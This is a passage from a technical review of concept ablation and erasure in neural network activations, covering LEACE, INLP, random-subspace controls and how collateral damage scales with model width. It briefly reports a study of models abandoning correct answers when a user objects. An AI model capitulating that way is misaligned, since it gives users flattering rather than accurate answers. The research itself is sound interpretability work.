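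Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, set a related problem for a single activation. They give each concept a direction c_i and measure its score as the dot product c_i·h. To erase concept i, they look for the activation h′ closest to h such that

c_i·h′ = 0 and c_j·h′ = c_j·h for every other concept j.

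The edit h′ − h must be perpendicular to every protected direction, so it can only use the part of c_i that lies outside their span. Call that part u. As long as u isn't zero, the solution is

h′ = h − (c_i·h)u/‖u‖².

If c_i lies in the span of the others, u is zero. The target's score is then a fixed combination of the protected scores, so holding those constant also holds the target's score constant. No solution exists unless the target's score was already zero.

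In the French and dog example, the part of the French direction outside the dog direction is u = (0.64, −0.48), with a squared length of 0.64. Erasing the French score from h = (2.6, 0.8) gives h′ = (0, 2.75), and the dog score stays at 2.2. But the true dog value is 1, and the other 1.2 is interference from French. Protecting the dog score therefore preserves this interference along with the true value, so a probe can still detect from the dog score that the text was French. LEACE would have changed the score to 1, the correct value.

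Canizales and colleagues write the general solution with a pseudoinverse, which gives an answer even when the concept directions are linearly dependent. If the constraints contradict each other, however, that answer is a compromise. For a tight frame, working through their formula gives

h′ = h − (m/n)(c_i·h)c_i,

which is an ordinary ablation at a fraction m/n of its full strength. With four concepts per dimension, the target's score falls by only a quarter, and the scores of overlapping concepts still change slightly.

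Protecting more directions also requires a longer edit, even while protection is still possible. If the p protected directions are random and the stream has width m, on average a fraction 1 − p/m of the target's squared length lies outside their span, so the edit has to be about 1/√(1 − p/m) times as long as one that protects nothing. Protecting 60 directions makes the edit about four times as long at width 64, but less than 1 per cent longer at width 4,096. A longer edit moves the activation further from those the later layers were trained on, and it changes every feature that isn't on the protected list.

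Canizales and colleagues used lists of 150 to 300 concepts to explain the decisions of image classifiers. They took the concept directions from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. They acknowledge that erasure procedures may in practice also change the scores of concepts the procedures are meant to preserve.

One of the alternatives tested rebuilds each activation from a short list of concepts, leaving out the ones to erase. In the VGG19 classifier, rebuilding often changed the prediction even when no concepts were left out, so the method was dropped for that model. Comparing an erased activation with the original would have attributed the effect of rebuilding to the erased concept.

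They also tested how the effects of erasing several concepts combine. They started with sets of concepts that were enough to maintain a prediction when all the others were erased, then restored up to ten of the erased concepts at random. The prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the classifier and the class. Whether a concept appears to matter can therefore depend on which other concepts the experimenter has erased.

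## Ablation experiments in narrow trained models

Small models are a good place to look for the k/m loss because even an ablation of modest rank removes a noticeable share of the average feature in a stream of width 64 or 128. Two studies from 2026 compared fitted subspaces with random ones in such models, and their results look contradictory. Sharma and colleagues found that removing two random dimensions out of 64 reduced a bracket-matching model's accuracy by about a fifth. Jiang found that some models of width 128 performed just as well after 100 random dimensions were removed.

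### A bracket-matching model of width 64

The main model in the bracket study has two layers with one attention head each. It learned sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Models of all three widths scored between 98.2 and 100 per cent on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket.

They fitted probes for nesting depth and distance to the output of the last layer. The distance probe maps the stream linearly into 32 dimensions, where the gap between the vectors at two positions should equal the number of steps between those positions in the tree of nested brackets. They then removed subspaces aligned with this probe at six ranks. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same rank at the same layer.

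| Rank k | Share of the stream, k/m | Accuracy lost, distance subspace (points) | Accuracy lost, random subspace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 19.7 ± 16.9 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.6 ± 1.7 | 30.1 ± 18.5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.5 ± 2.8 | 48.5 ± 25.8 |
| 16 | 25% | 31.6 ± 44.7 | 62.5 ± 26.2 |
| 32 | 50% | 45.8 ± 45.8 | 75.1 ± 22.0 |
| 64 | 100% | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.9 ± 1.8 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. At rank 64 both ablations delete the whole stream, so the difference between their results is noise. The rank-64 row also pools results from five models, while the other rows come from one.

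The results vary too much to put much weight on the averages. At rank 2, the standard deviation of the random control is almost as large as its mean, so removing some random pairs of directions must have done little harm and removing others a great deal. The variation is more extreme for the distance subspace at rank 16, where the mean loss is 31.6 points and the standard deviation is 44.7. Losses between 0 and 100 points with that mean can't have a standard deviation much above 46, so the loss must have been close to 0 in most runs and close to 100 in the rest.

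The difference between removing random and fitted subspaces is clearer at ranks 2 to 8. At rank 8, removing the random subspace lowered performance by 48.5 points and removing the fitted one lowered it by 1.5, although both would take the same average amount from the features of a tight frame. The features that the model's output depends on must therefore lie mostly outside the distance subspace, which is closer to the orthogonal case derived earlier.

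Sharma and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't use the distance geometry to make its predictions. However, the probe was weak. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances and were less accurate than always guessing the average, so removing its subspace may have left much of the distance information in place. Depth was easier to read, with a correlation of 0.67, and removing it also had little effect. In four harder variants, with up to 40 bracket types and nesting up to 18 deep, removal did not reduce performance.

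Disrupting attention had a much larger effect. At a closing bracket, the second layer directs about 98 per cent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection reduced performance by 96.7 points in the harder variants, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection.

A further test complicates the conclusion about distance. An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing two vectors derived from the stream, a query and a key. Removing the probe-aligned directions from both, at rank 8, lowered the attention on the matching bracket by 0.78. The directions therefore seem to matter when they are removed from the queries and keys, but not when they are removed from the stream. This is probably because of where the stream ablation took place. If the researchers removed the subspace where they fitted the probe, at the output of the last layer, attention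 had already been computed and the ablation could affect only the output layer. They describe no matched random control for the query and key test, which is a serious gap because the model is so sensitive to random removal.

### The refit check

Jiang trained four-layer models of width 128 on three tasks. In the parity task, the model reports at each position whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged, which gives six possible answers. In the bracket task, it reports the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10. The models were transformers, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained four models for each combination of task and architecture, for a total of 60.

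The refit check has four steps:

1. Fit a probe for the target at some layer.
2. Project the probe's direction out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the ablated activations.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

If the ablation had removed the target, a new probe would do worse. But after the removal of one direction, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 models. The other two were both Mamba models trained on parity. Accuracy also recovered with new probes when Jiang removed all K − 1 directions of a probe with K possible answers.

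Jiang explains this with a two-dimensional stream that stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe that happens to read the first coordinate yields the direction (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's behaviour collapses if its later layers read the first coordinate and doesn't change if they read the second, although y remains in the stream either way. Jiang's transformers behaved like the first case on bracket depth, losing close to a third of their accuracy when the probe's direction was removed, while a new probe still read depth perfectly.

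The check doesn't always give this result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) applied it to a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. For each square, a probe distinguished three states with 99.4 per cent accuracy. After the two directions that separate the states were removed, a new probe reached only 33 per cent, which is chance.

The equal-means condition from the work on LEACE accounts for both outcomes. Evidently the Othello directions spanned, or nearly spanned, the differences between the class means and Jiang's didn't, possibly because Jiang fitted probes to activations rescaled to equal variance in every coordinate. Converting the probe's weights back to the original stream gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary, which can turn the direction away from the difference of means.

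### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Jiang used INLP to make the target unreadable, removing one probe direction after another, up to a limit of 100. Jiang then removed that subspace inside the running model and compared the damage with that from removing a matched random subspace. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that three of the five architectures lost, at a common rank of 32 and at the rank where INLP stopped.

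| Task | Model | INLP, rank 32 | Random, rank 32 | Stopping rank | INLP, stopping rank | Random, stopping rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 82.9 ± 11.2% | 3.8 ± 2.9% | 100 | 93.2 ± 4.0% | 58.6 ± 4.3% |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 56.4 ± 19.8% | 3.2 ± 5.3% | 100 | 69.9 ± 16.1% | 30.7 ± 6.0% |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 57.1 ± 13.2% | 28.1 ± 22.3% | 100 | 85.7 ± 5.5% | 63.1 ± 14.4% |
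| Parity | Transformer | 51.6 ± 41.9% | 0.0 ± 0.1% | 96 | 94.5 ± 5.3% | 0.1 ± 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 36.8 ± 45.9% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 72 | 46.4 ± 39.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 44.6 ± 22.8% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 100 | 96.5 ± 4.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| Permutations | Transformer | 49.1 ± 11.4% | 0.4 ± 0.3% | 96 | 96.8 ± 1.0% | 3.9 ± 2.4% |
| Permutations | Mamba | 42.7 ± 16.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 97 | 97.4 ± 3.0% | 1.0 ± 0.4% |
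| Permutations | LSTM | 28.8 ± 9.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 100 | 92.5 ± 7.8% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |

On parity and permutations, removing one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9 per cent, but removing the INLP subspace lowered it by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9 per cent. The exception was Mamba on parity, where results varied widely across the four runs. In one run, removing only 23 directions with INLP reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, close to chance, yet the model still solved the task.

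The stopping rank is useless for comparing models on bracket depth. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every run, and removing 100 random dimensions out of 128 reduced performance by between 31 and 64 per cent across the five architectures. Jiang therefore compares the models at rank 32. At that rank, the effect of removing the INLP directions is clearly distinct from the random control in the transformer and both Mambas. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and the GRU, because the random control alone reduced their performance by 28 and 14 per cent respectively.

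The erasure was also incomplete in many runs. After 100 directions were removed, new probes still predicted bracket depth with 31 to 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 9 per cent for guessing.

These ranks are high partly because of INLP. By the equal-means condition, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to defeat every linear probe for parity, while permutations require five and bracket depth ten. Random controls at these lower ranks would do far less damage, but such small edits would leave more information for nonlinear readouts.

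### The same tests at width 768

Jiang repeated the erasure in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two pretrained language models of width 768, after fine-tuning them on parity or bracket depth. The limit was now 256 directions, a third of the stream.

On parity, erasing the subspace reduced Pythia's performance by 71 ± 35 per cent and Mamba's by 89 ± 19 per cent, while erasing random subspaces reduced it by 2.4 and 1.3 per cent. On bracket depth, erasing the subspace reduced Pythia's performance by 92 ± 10 per cent and Mamba's by 71 ± 15 per cent, but erasing random subspaces also reduced it by 42 ± 15 and 10 ± 9 per cent. Removing a random third of the stream therefore barely affected Pythia on parity but badly impaired it on bracket depth.

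Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit. Jiang treats the measured damage as a lower bound on the damage from complete erasure, and attributes the other runs' failure to reach chance to redundancy, meaning that a wider stream holds the target in more places. The number of INLP passes is an uncertain measure of redundancy, for the reason just given.

Removing random directions could also do damage at low rank. Removing ten of them, 1.3 per cent of the stream, reduced performance on bracket depth by up to 12.9 per cent in Pythia-160M and 16.3 per cent in Mamba-130M, depending on the layer. On parity, removing a single random direction did at least as much damage as removing the probe's own direction in 10 of Pythia's 12 layers and 22 of Mamba's 24. The bracket-matching model is therefore not the only one in which fitted directions were safer to remove than random ones.

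Because of results like these, a random control can't be treated as a baseline of zero. The right null hypothesis, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* states, is that removing a random subspace does as much damage as removing the fitted one, not that removing the fitted one does nothing. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reached a similar view after rotating random subspaces of rank 12 in larger language models. Many of the changed outputs had real differences in content, which the paper attributes to chance overlap with meaningful directions. It therefore compares the two interventions within each model.

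### Matching the variance

A matched random subspace has the same rank as the fitted one but usually holds much less of the activations' variance. Perhaps removing any direction with as much variance as the probe's would do the same harm. Jiang tested this with energy-matched controls, where "energy" means the variance of the activations along a direction. For each probe direction, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and removed the 200 closest to it in variance, one at a time. Jiang aimed for variances within 20 per cent of the probe direction's, and widened that range if fewer than 200 of the random directions fell inside it.

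These controls did almost no damage, with a maximum of 0.4 per cent across all 32 cases. In the transformers trained on bracket depth, the damage averaged 0.0001 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the probe direction. Jiang concludes that the damage is specific to the probe direction and doesn't result from the amount of variance removed.

The control is weaker than it sounds because, at width 128, random sampling can't supply 200 directions that match the variance of most probe directions. Jiang reports that in most cases the probe direction had tens of times the variance of a random one. Even if a single direction held all the variance in the stream, only about 2 per cent of random directions, or 200 in 10,000, would have more than five times the average. The 200 controls for a probe direction with 30 times the average must therefore have had much less variance than it did. Building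 a control from the directions of highest variance would be a stricter test.

The probe figures in this comparison are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Here the damage from removing one direction from the parity transformers is 32 per cent, but elsewhere the paper gives a maximum of 4.9 per cent for single directions on that task.

In the pretrained Mamba, removing the parity probe's direction reduced performance by only 0.02 per cent. That direction had no more variance than a random one, so removing it barely changed the activations, and the small drop isn't evidence that the model didn't need it. Jiang sets aside any single-direction result where the probe direction has less than three times the variance of a random direction.

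### Why random removal hurts some models and not others

The fraction of the stream removed, k/m, is a poor guide to lost accuracy. Removing 3.1 per cent lowered accuracy by 20 points in the bracket-matching model, while removing 78 per cent did not lower it at all in the parity LSTM. Both results are possible because k/m measures how much the average feature shrinks, and shrinking every reading by the same factor doesn't change which answer scores highest.

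A short derivation shows what does change it. Suppose the output layer scores two answers with two readout vectors, and let d be their difference, so that the first answer wins when h·d is positive. After an ablation this margin becomes

h·d − h·Pd.

If the removed subspace is random, the average margin is (1 − k/m) times the old one, which has the same sign. The margin can change sign only because P varies from draw to draw. When h and d are nearly perpendicular, the standard deviation of h·Pd is

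‖h‖ ‖d‖ √( k(m − k) / (m(m − 1)(m + 2)) ),

which is about ‖h‖ ‖d‖ √k/m when k is much smaller than m.

Removing about 96 of the parity transformer's 128 dimensions shrinks the margin to a quarter of its original size, and the random part is about 0.04 of ‖h‖‖d‖, so the decision is safe if the cosine between h and d is well above 0.15. The model can easily meet this condition because it only has to separate odd from even and can put much of its final state along d.

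For the bracket-matching model at rank 2, the margin keeps 97 per cent of its size and the random part is about 0.02 of ‖h‖‖d‖. A 20-point loss would require many decisions to rest on cosines of only a few hundredths. This could happen if most of the stream's length is unrelated to which bracket comes next, for example if it is a mean activation shared by all inputs. Removing a random subspace that overlaps with this large shared component can shift every score at once. Some draws would overlap with it much more than others, which would also explain the wide spread. Sharma and colleagues don't report the margins or the mean activation, so this is a guess.

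Other differences between the experiments probably contribute:

- **The number of answers.** Parity has two and bracket depth has 11, while the bracket-matching model has to choose among 20 types of closing bracket. With more competitors, it is likelier that one of them overtakes the right answer. In Jiang's models too, random removal was most harmful on bracket depth.
- **The layer.** Jiang removed each subspace at the first layer where the target was readable. For parity and permutations this was nearly always the last layer, with little computation left to disturb. For bracket depth it was an earlier one. Depth matters for fitted directions as well: in the pretrained Mamba, removing the bracket-depth direction cost 46 ± 20 per cent five blocks from the end and 0.7 per cent in the last block.
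- **The architecture.** At rank 32, random removal on bracket depth cost the LSTM and GRU several times as much as the transformer. Recurrent networks pass their state from one position to the next, so errors may build up along the sequence.
- **Redundancy.** If the output layer reads a target along many directions, a random subspace is unlikely to weaken all of them enough to matter.

Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Width alone can't be the explanation, since Pythia-160M lost more on bracket depth when a third of its stream was removed than the four-layer transformer did when a quarter of its much narrower stream was removed.

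### Damage outside the trained task

Each model in these two studies was trained or fine-tuned on a single task, and the researchers measured damage on that same task. A fall in accuracy after random removal shows that the stream held something needed for the task. It doesn't show how much an ablation aimed at one feature damages unrelated ones, because neither study tracked any unrelated features.

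The ablation does not show that superposition caused the damage, since removing a random subspace also harms features that are orthogonal to each other. Measurements by Bereska and colleagues on algorithmic tasks suggest that these models may have little superposition. Parity needs only one bit, and the bracket-matching model has a vocabulary of 42 tokens, so at width 64 its output layer could give every token its own dimension.

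In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) measured other features directly, in a model much simpler than a transformer. The model compresses 16 independent features, each present on a tenth of inputs, into four dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. They placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions on one line, gave the rest random directions, and trained only the readout.

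Removing B's direction made B unreadable, as intended. Averaged over 30 models, it also raised the squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.041, so the ablated model did worse than one that ignored A. A's own contribution was gone, but A's readout still responded to interference from other features. LEACE did only slightly better, with an error of 0.044.

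Error rose much less for the remaining 14 features. The average error over all the features except B rose from 0.0228 to 0.0276, which works out to a rise of about 0.003 for each of the 14, compared with 0.025 for A. The geometry predicts a larger rise for A because A loses all its squared length, while a feature with a random direction in four dimensions loses k/m, or a quarter, on average.

The researchers chose the overlap between A and B, but training can also produce it. When Samanta and colleagues let the model learn its own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. The count rose to 116 of 240 under the setting that most strongly discouraged the two features from occurring together.

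The closest test in transformers is in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026). Its models, of width 128, have to infer the rule that generated a sequence, such as the bias of a die. Three common rules generated 90 per cent of the training data, and many rare rules generated the rest. The researchers computed the average activation for each common rule and removed the two-dimensional subspace spanned by the differences between these averages. They then measured how much of the benefit of earlier context the model lost, both on the common rules and on rules it had never seen.

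| Type of sequence | Loss on common rules | Loss on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% |

A loss above 100 per cent means that the model predicted worse than it would without the earlier sequence. The ablation destroyed most or all of the model's ability to use the common rules and did little harm to its ability to learn new ones. Yan and colleagues also found a second subspace, perpendicular to the first, whose removal had the opposite effect, with losses of 85 to 100 per cent on new rules and 2 to 4 per cent on common ones. Removing random directions of the same rank caused losses of 2 to 3 per cent. In that test they subtracted more than the full component along the subspace, so the effects may be larger than those of a plain projection.

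A narrow transformer can therefore keep two abilities separate enough that removing one largely spares the other. This separation developed during training, and only in models that had seen many rare rules. With few rare rules, the activations for new sequences stayed largely inside the subspace for the common ones, where an ablation would have damaged both abilities. The two abilities are also closely related, since both make the same kind of prediction on the same kind of sequence. A direct test of the k/m loss would need a narrow transformer with many known, unrelated features, each measured separately after the ablation.

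## Ablation in wide language models and comparisons across width

Removing one direction from the residual stream of a wide model should cause very little collateral loss. At width 8,192, it removes an average of 0.012 per cent of each feature's squared length, 128 times less than at width 64. Recent experiments with random controls in large models mostly fit this prediction, but they rarely measured anything other than the behaviour or concept under study.

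### Random directions in a 70-billion-parameter model

*From Behavior to Mechanism* ran its ablations in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. This model often asks clarifying questions instead of answering when a request conflicts mildly with its trained values, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. The study fitted a difference-of-means direction for this behavior at layer 40 on 50 prompts, projected it out at all 80 layers, and tested the model on 50 other prompts. It then repeated the experiment with the two sets swapped.

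| Direction removed | Clarifying questions, first test set | Clarifying questions, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Random | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Removing a random direction changed the model's completions on 42 of the 50 prompts in the first set and 44 in the second. But the judges' label for the type of response changed on only four prompts in the first set and none in the second.

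The rewording is weak evidence of damage. The model always chose the most likely next token, so a tiny disturbance could tip a near-tie between two words and change the rest of the answer. Changes in arithmetic can have a similar effect. When *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* switched a model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, about a tenth of its outcome labels changed. In the Llama experiment, 2 of 50 labels differed between a local copy of the model and the hosted service, with no ablation in either. The four and zero changes after random removal are close to that background level.

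The test used only one random direction per set. This matters less in a wide stream, where even a direction that removes several times the average amount from a feature removes well under a tenth of a per cent of it. The small number of prompts is a bigger limitation, since finding no changes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The capitulation study measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Removing its fitted direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered this rate from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, a fall of 4.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). As a control, the study removed a direction that had failed an earlier validation test from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which changed the rate by −2.1 points (−5.9 to 2.1). In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a direction that had barely passed the test changed the rate by 1.4 points (−2.0 to 4.8).

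These results suggest that ablation doesn't automatically shift the behaviour. But the control and the main effect come from different models, so the comparison doesn't show how Qwen2.5-7B would respond to losing a different direction. The study also kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This makes sense for measuring capitulation, but it excludes questions that the model could no longer answer correctly after ablation, which is where collateral loss of knowledge would appear.

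### Concept and random directions in 29 models

Henry provides broader evidence that removing random directions has little effect. Henry measured a separation score at the model's last layer, defined as the distance between the average activations of texts with and without a concept, divided by the spread within each group. For each model-concept pair, Henry removed the concept direction and then ten random directions, one at a time.

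The concept direction reduced separation more than all ten random directions in each of the 472 combinations analysed. The median ratio between the two effects was 2,552, but such ratios grow with width, so they don't measure effect size.

The perfect record against random directions is also partly due to selection. Henry started with 493 combinations and left out 21 in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce separation. Most of these were in GPT-2 small, where the ablation increased separation for 12 of the 17 concepts, and GPT-2 medium, where it did so for 10. No other model had such a case.

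Narrowness can't explain these failures, because Pythia-160M and OPT-125M have the same width and number of layers as GPT-2 small and neither had the problem. Henry doesn't identify a cause. The score is a ratio, so it can rise if an ablation shrinks the spread within each group proportionally more than the distance between the groups, but it isn't clear whether that happened here.

The random results also measure collateral loss. Removing a direction unrelated to a concept reduced the concept's separation by an average of 0.07 per cent. However, Henry measured separation in the activations and didn't test whether the models' outputs changed.

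### Removing one direction or ten

There is less reason to expect small collateral loss when an ablation removes several directions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examines three models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. The other two reuse layers within a single pass. Ouro-2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in these experiments.

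Wang and Reid assigned each token a direction at each layer, based on how changes in the stream at that layer affect the model's output on average. They then removed directions and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

| Directions removed | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for an unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One, for the concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
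| One, for the answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| Ten, for random tokens | 97% | 87–97% | 87–97% |
| Ten that best reconstruct the current state | 64% | 14% (second loop only) | 4% |

Removing one unrelated direction changed no answers, but removing ten changed 3 to 13 per cent of them. This is more than would be expected from the rank alone, since ten dimensions are only 0.5 per cent of a stream of width 2,048. One likely reason is that token directions are not uniformly random. Wang and Reid chose them because they affect the output, so they probably lie in a part of the stream that the model uses heavily.

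The removals can also accumulate across layers, because a token's direction differs from one layer to the next. In Qwen, Wang and Reid intervened from layer 24 to layer 48, so removing ten directions per layer could remove 250 different directions. If the subspaces were independent and random, a feature present from the start would lose about 5 per cent of its squared length at width 5,120.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. For each position and layer, Wang and Reid chose the ten token directions that best reconstructed the stream. These directions can cover several concepts, including the answer, and they hold more of the activation than ten random ones. The drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on what they contain, but it doesn't show how much removing one concept damages others.

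The effect of rank was clearest in Ouro. Removing the concept's direction only during the second loop left all 42 correct answers intact, while removing ten directions in that loop left only 6. Wang and Reid's explanation is that the later loops can rebuild one missing direction from the context, but not ten.

Some concepts also need a high-rank ablation because the model spreads them over many directions. Henry reports that removing a concept's estimated direction in Gemma-2-2B did not lower a probe's score on new texts, which was 0.948 before and 0.95 after, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. By one measure of effective dimension, the differences between matched texts with and without a concept were spread over 20 to 78 directions in Gemma-2 and 3 to 14 in other model families.

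Removing 78 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would take 3.4 per cent from the average feature, compared with 0.04 per cent for a single dimension. A wide stream therefore keeps the average loss very small only if the concept occupies few dimensions.

### Effects on unrelated abilities

Neither the Llama study of clarifying questions nor the capitulation study tested its ablated models on unrelated tasks. Researchers more often run such tests after steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the stream instead of removing the component along it:

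h′ = h + αv.

Steering usually disturbs unrelated readouts more than ablation does, so steering results tend to overstate the side effects of ablation. Adding αv changes a readout along a unit vector w by α(v·w), while removing v changes it by −(h·v)(v·w). If v is random, h·v is typically about ‖h‖/√m. With a steering strength of α = ρ‖h‖, steering therefore disturbs the readout about ρ√m times as much as removing a random direction does. At width m = 8,192 and ρ = 0.2, that is a factor of 18. The factor is smaller for a fitted direction, because the stream usually has a larger component along it.

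Even so, side effects are often small. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models along directions for moral concepts and tested them on the same 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. At the steering strengths used for the main results, no model's accuracy fell by more than 2.25 percentage points.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a two-dimensional plane instead of adding a vector. It tested models at every 10 degrees around the circle on shortened versions of standard benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same and sometimes exceeded the unsteered model's, but Qwen2.5-3B did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper attributes this to interference from other features in the plane and suggests that smaller models are more susceptible. This fits the argument about width, but one outlier could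 have many other causes. Some of the variation on grade-school maths problems also came from the format of the answers, because the scoring could miss correct ones.

Width doesn't guarantee that side effects will be small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, the same wide model in which removing a random direction had almost no effect on behaviour. One of its methods, StTP, largely preserved the model's abilities when steering towards compassion, but steering towards honesty lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points and also reduced scores on two tests of conversation and instruction-following.

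The paper traces this to the rule for when to intervene. In this model, neutral text falls on the dishonest side of the method's decision boundary, so the method pushed activations that needed no correction. The damage here seems to have come from intervening too often and too strongly. Overlap between honesty and other features may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the damage.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also found that the number of steered positions matters. When it steered only the last prompt token, its own method and the comparison method had similar MMLU scores. When it steered every token, the comparison method's best settings collapsed on MMLU and produced fragments of web addresses, while its own method had only small side effects.

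Fluency is a weaker test than any of these benchmarks. The clarifying-question study also added the fitted direction to Llama-3.3-70B at a strength of 12, roughly the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer, and the model's answers stayed fluent and on topic. The study didn't test whether the model had lost any knowledge.

Comparing the side effects of interventions is also of little use unless the interventions have similar effects on their target, since a method can preserve every other ability by hardly changing anything. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore plots the loss of accuracy in general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics against how strongly the output expresses the intended concept, for two sizes of Gemma-2.

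### What a benchmark average can hide

Average accuracy on a benchmark weights each feature by how many of the benchmark's questions depend on it. If a feature matters for a fraction p of questions, and losing it lowers accuracy on those questions by Δ, the average falls by only pΔ.

For example, an average MMLU subject makes up 1.75 per cent of the exam. If a model's accuracy in one subject fell from 70 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, its overall score would fall by 0.8 points. The limit of 2.25 points in the study of moral concepts is therefore large enough to include almost three such falls. There is no evidence that this happened, but the overall score isn't enough to rule it out.

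Narrower features are even easier to miss. If a feature matters for one question in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 questions has an 82 per cent chance of containing none that need it. Losing the feature completely would lower the expected score by at most 0.01 points.

A stable average limits how widespread serious damage can be. If an ablation destroyed 1,000 such features, each needed for different questions, accuracy could fall by 10 points, and a benchmark would show it. A stable average is still consistent with serious damage to a few rare features, or with damage to many features that is too slight to change the answers.

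Gains and losses can also cancel. In the first Llama test set, removing a random direction lowered the number of clarifying responses from 21 to 19, but four labels changed, with three clarifying responses lost and one gained. Counting changed labels is therefore more informative than comparing totals, though some changes will be background variation.

Ablation may also do the most collateral damage to rare features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks on features with unequal frequencies. When the networks represented nearly all the features, the most frequent ones had longer vectors with small overlaps, close to the theoretical minimum, while the less frequent ones had shorter vectors that overlapped more. If language models arrange their features the same way, ablation will tend to do more damage to the rare features, which benchmarks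 test least.

### Measured overlap and loss at different widths

Liu and colleagues also measured overlap in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and used its row of the output matrix as the feature's direction. The output matrix converts the final stream into a score for each possible next token. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m.

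This is good evidence that pairwise overlap shrinks with width in trained models, but random directions would give the same result, so it doesn't show that training separates features better than chance on average. The rows are also readouts for tokens at the end of the model, so concepts in the middle layers may be arranged differently.

Two sets of ablations allow a rough comparison of damage across widths at a fixed rank. In the first, Henry removed one random direction at a time from models with widths from 512 to 5,120. The loss of separation fell with width m as m^−0.8, so doubling the width reduced the loss by a little over 40 per cent instead of half. The correlation between the loss of separation and 1/m was only 0.56.

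The second comes from the random controls in the LEACE paper, which removed a random subspace from every layer of four Pythia models. The subspace's rank depended on the number of part-of-speech tags, so it should have been the same in each model. The last column scales the rise in the smallest model by 1/m.

| Model | Width | Layers | Rise in loss (bits per byte) | Rise expected from 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
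| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agreement is close, but the losses were rounded to two decimal places, so the error in the smaller rises could be as large as the rises themselves. The wider models also have more layers, and the experimenters removed a subspace at every layer. If the damage had added up across layers, the rise in Pythia-12B would have been about 0.04.

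These results support the geometry, but they are weaker evidence about real ablations than they seem, because the average loss to a random subspace is always k/m and so must fall as width grows. A stricter test, which none of these studies includes, would measure how much removing a fitted direction damages unrelated features and how that damage changes with width alone.

### Why width is hard to isolate

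Wider models may hold more features, which complicates comparisons across width. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using tokens, because vocabulary size is largely independent of width. With 50,000 tokens, removing one token's direction takes, on average over tokens, a total of at least 64 units of squared length from the others at width 768 and at least 8.8 at width 5,120. If the number of features instead grows in proportion to width, this minimum total stays the same but is spread over more features.

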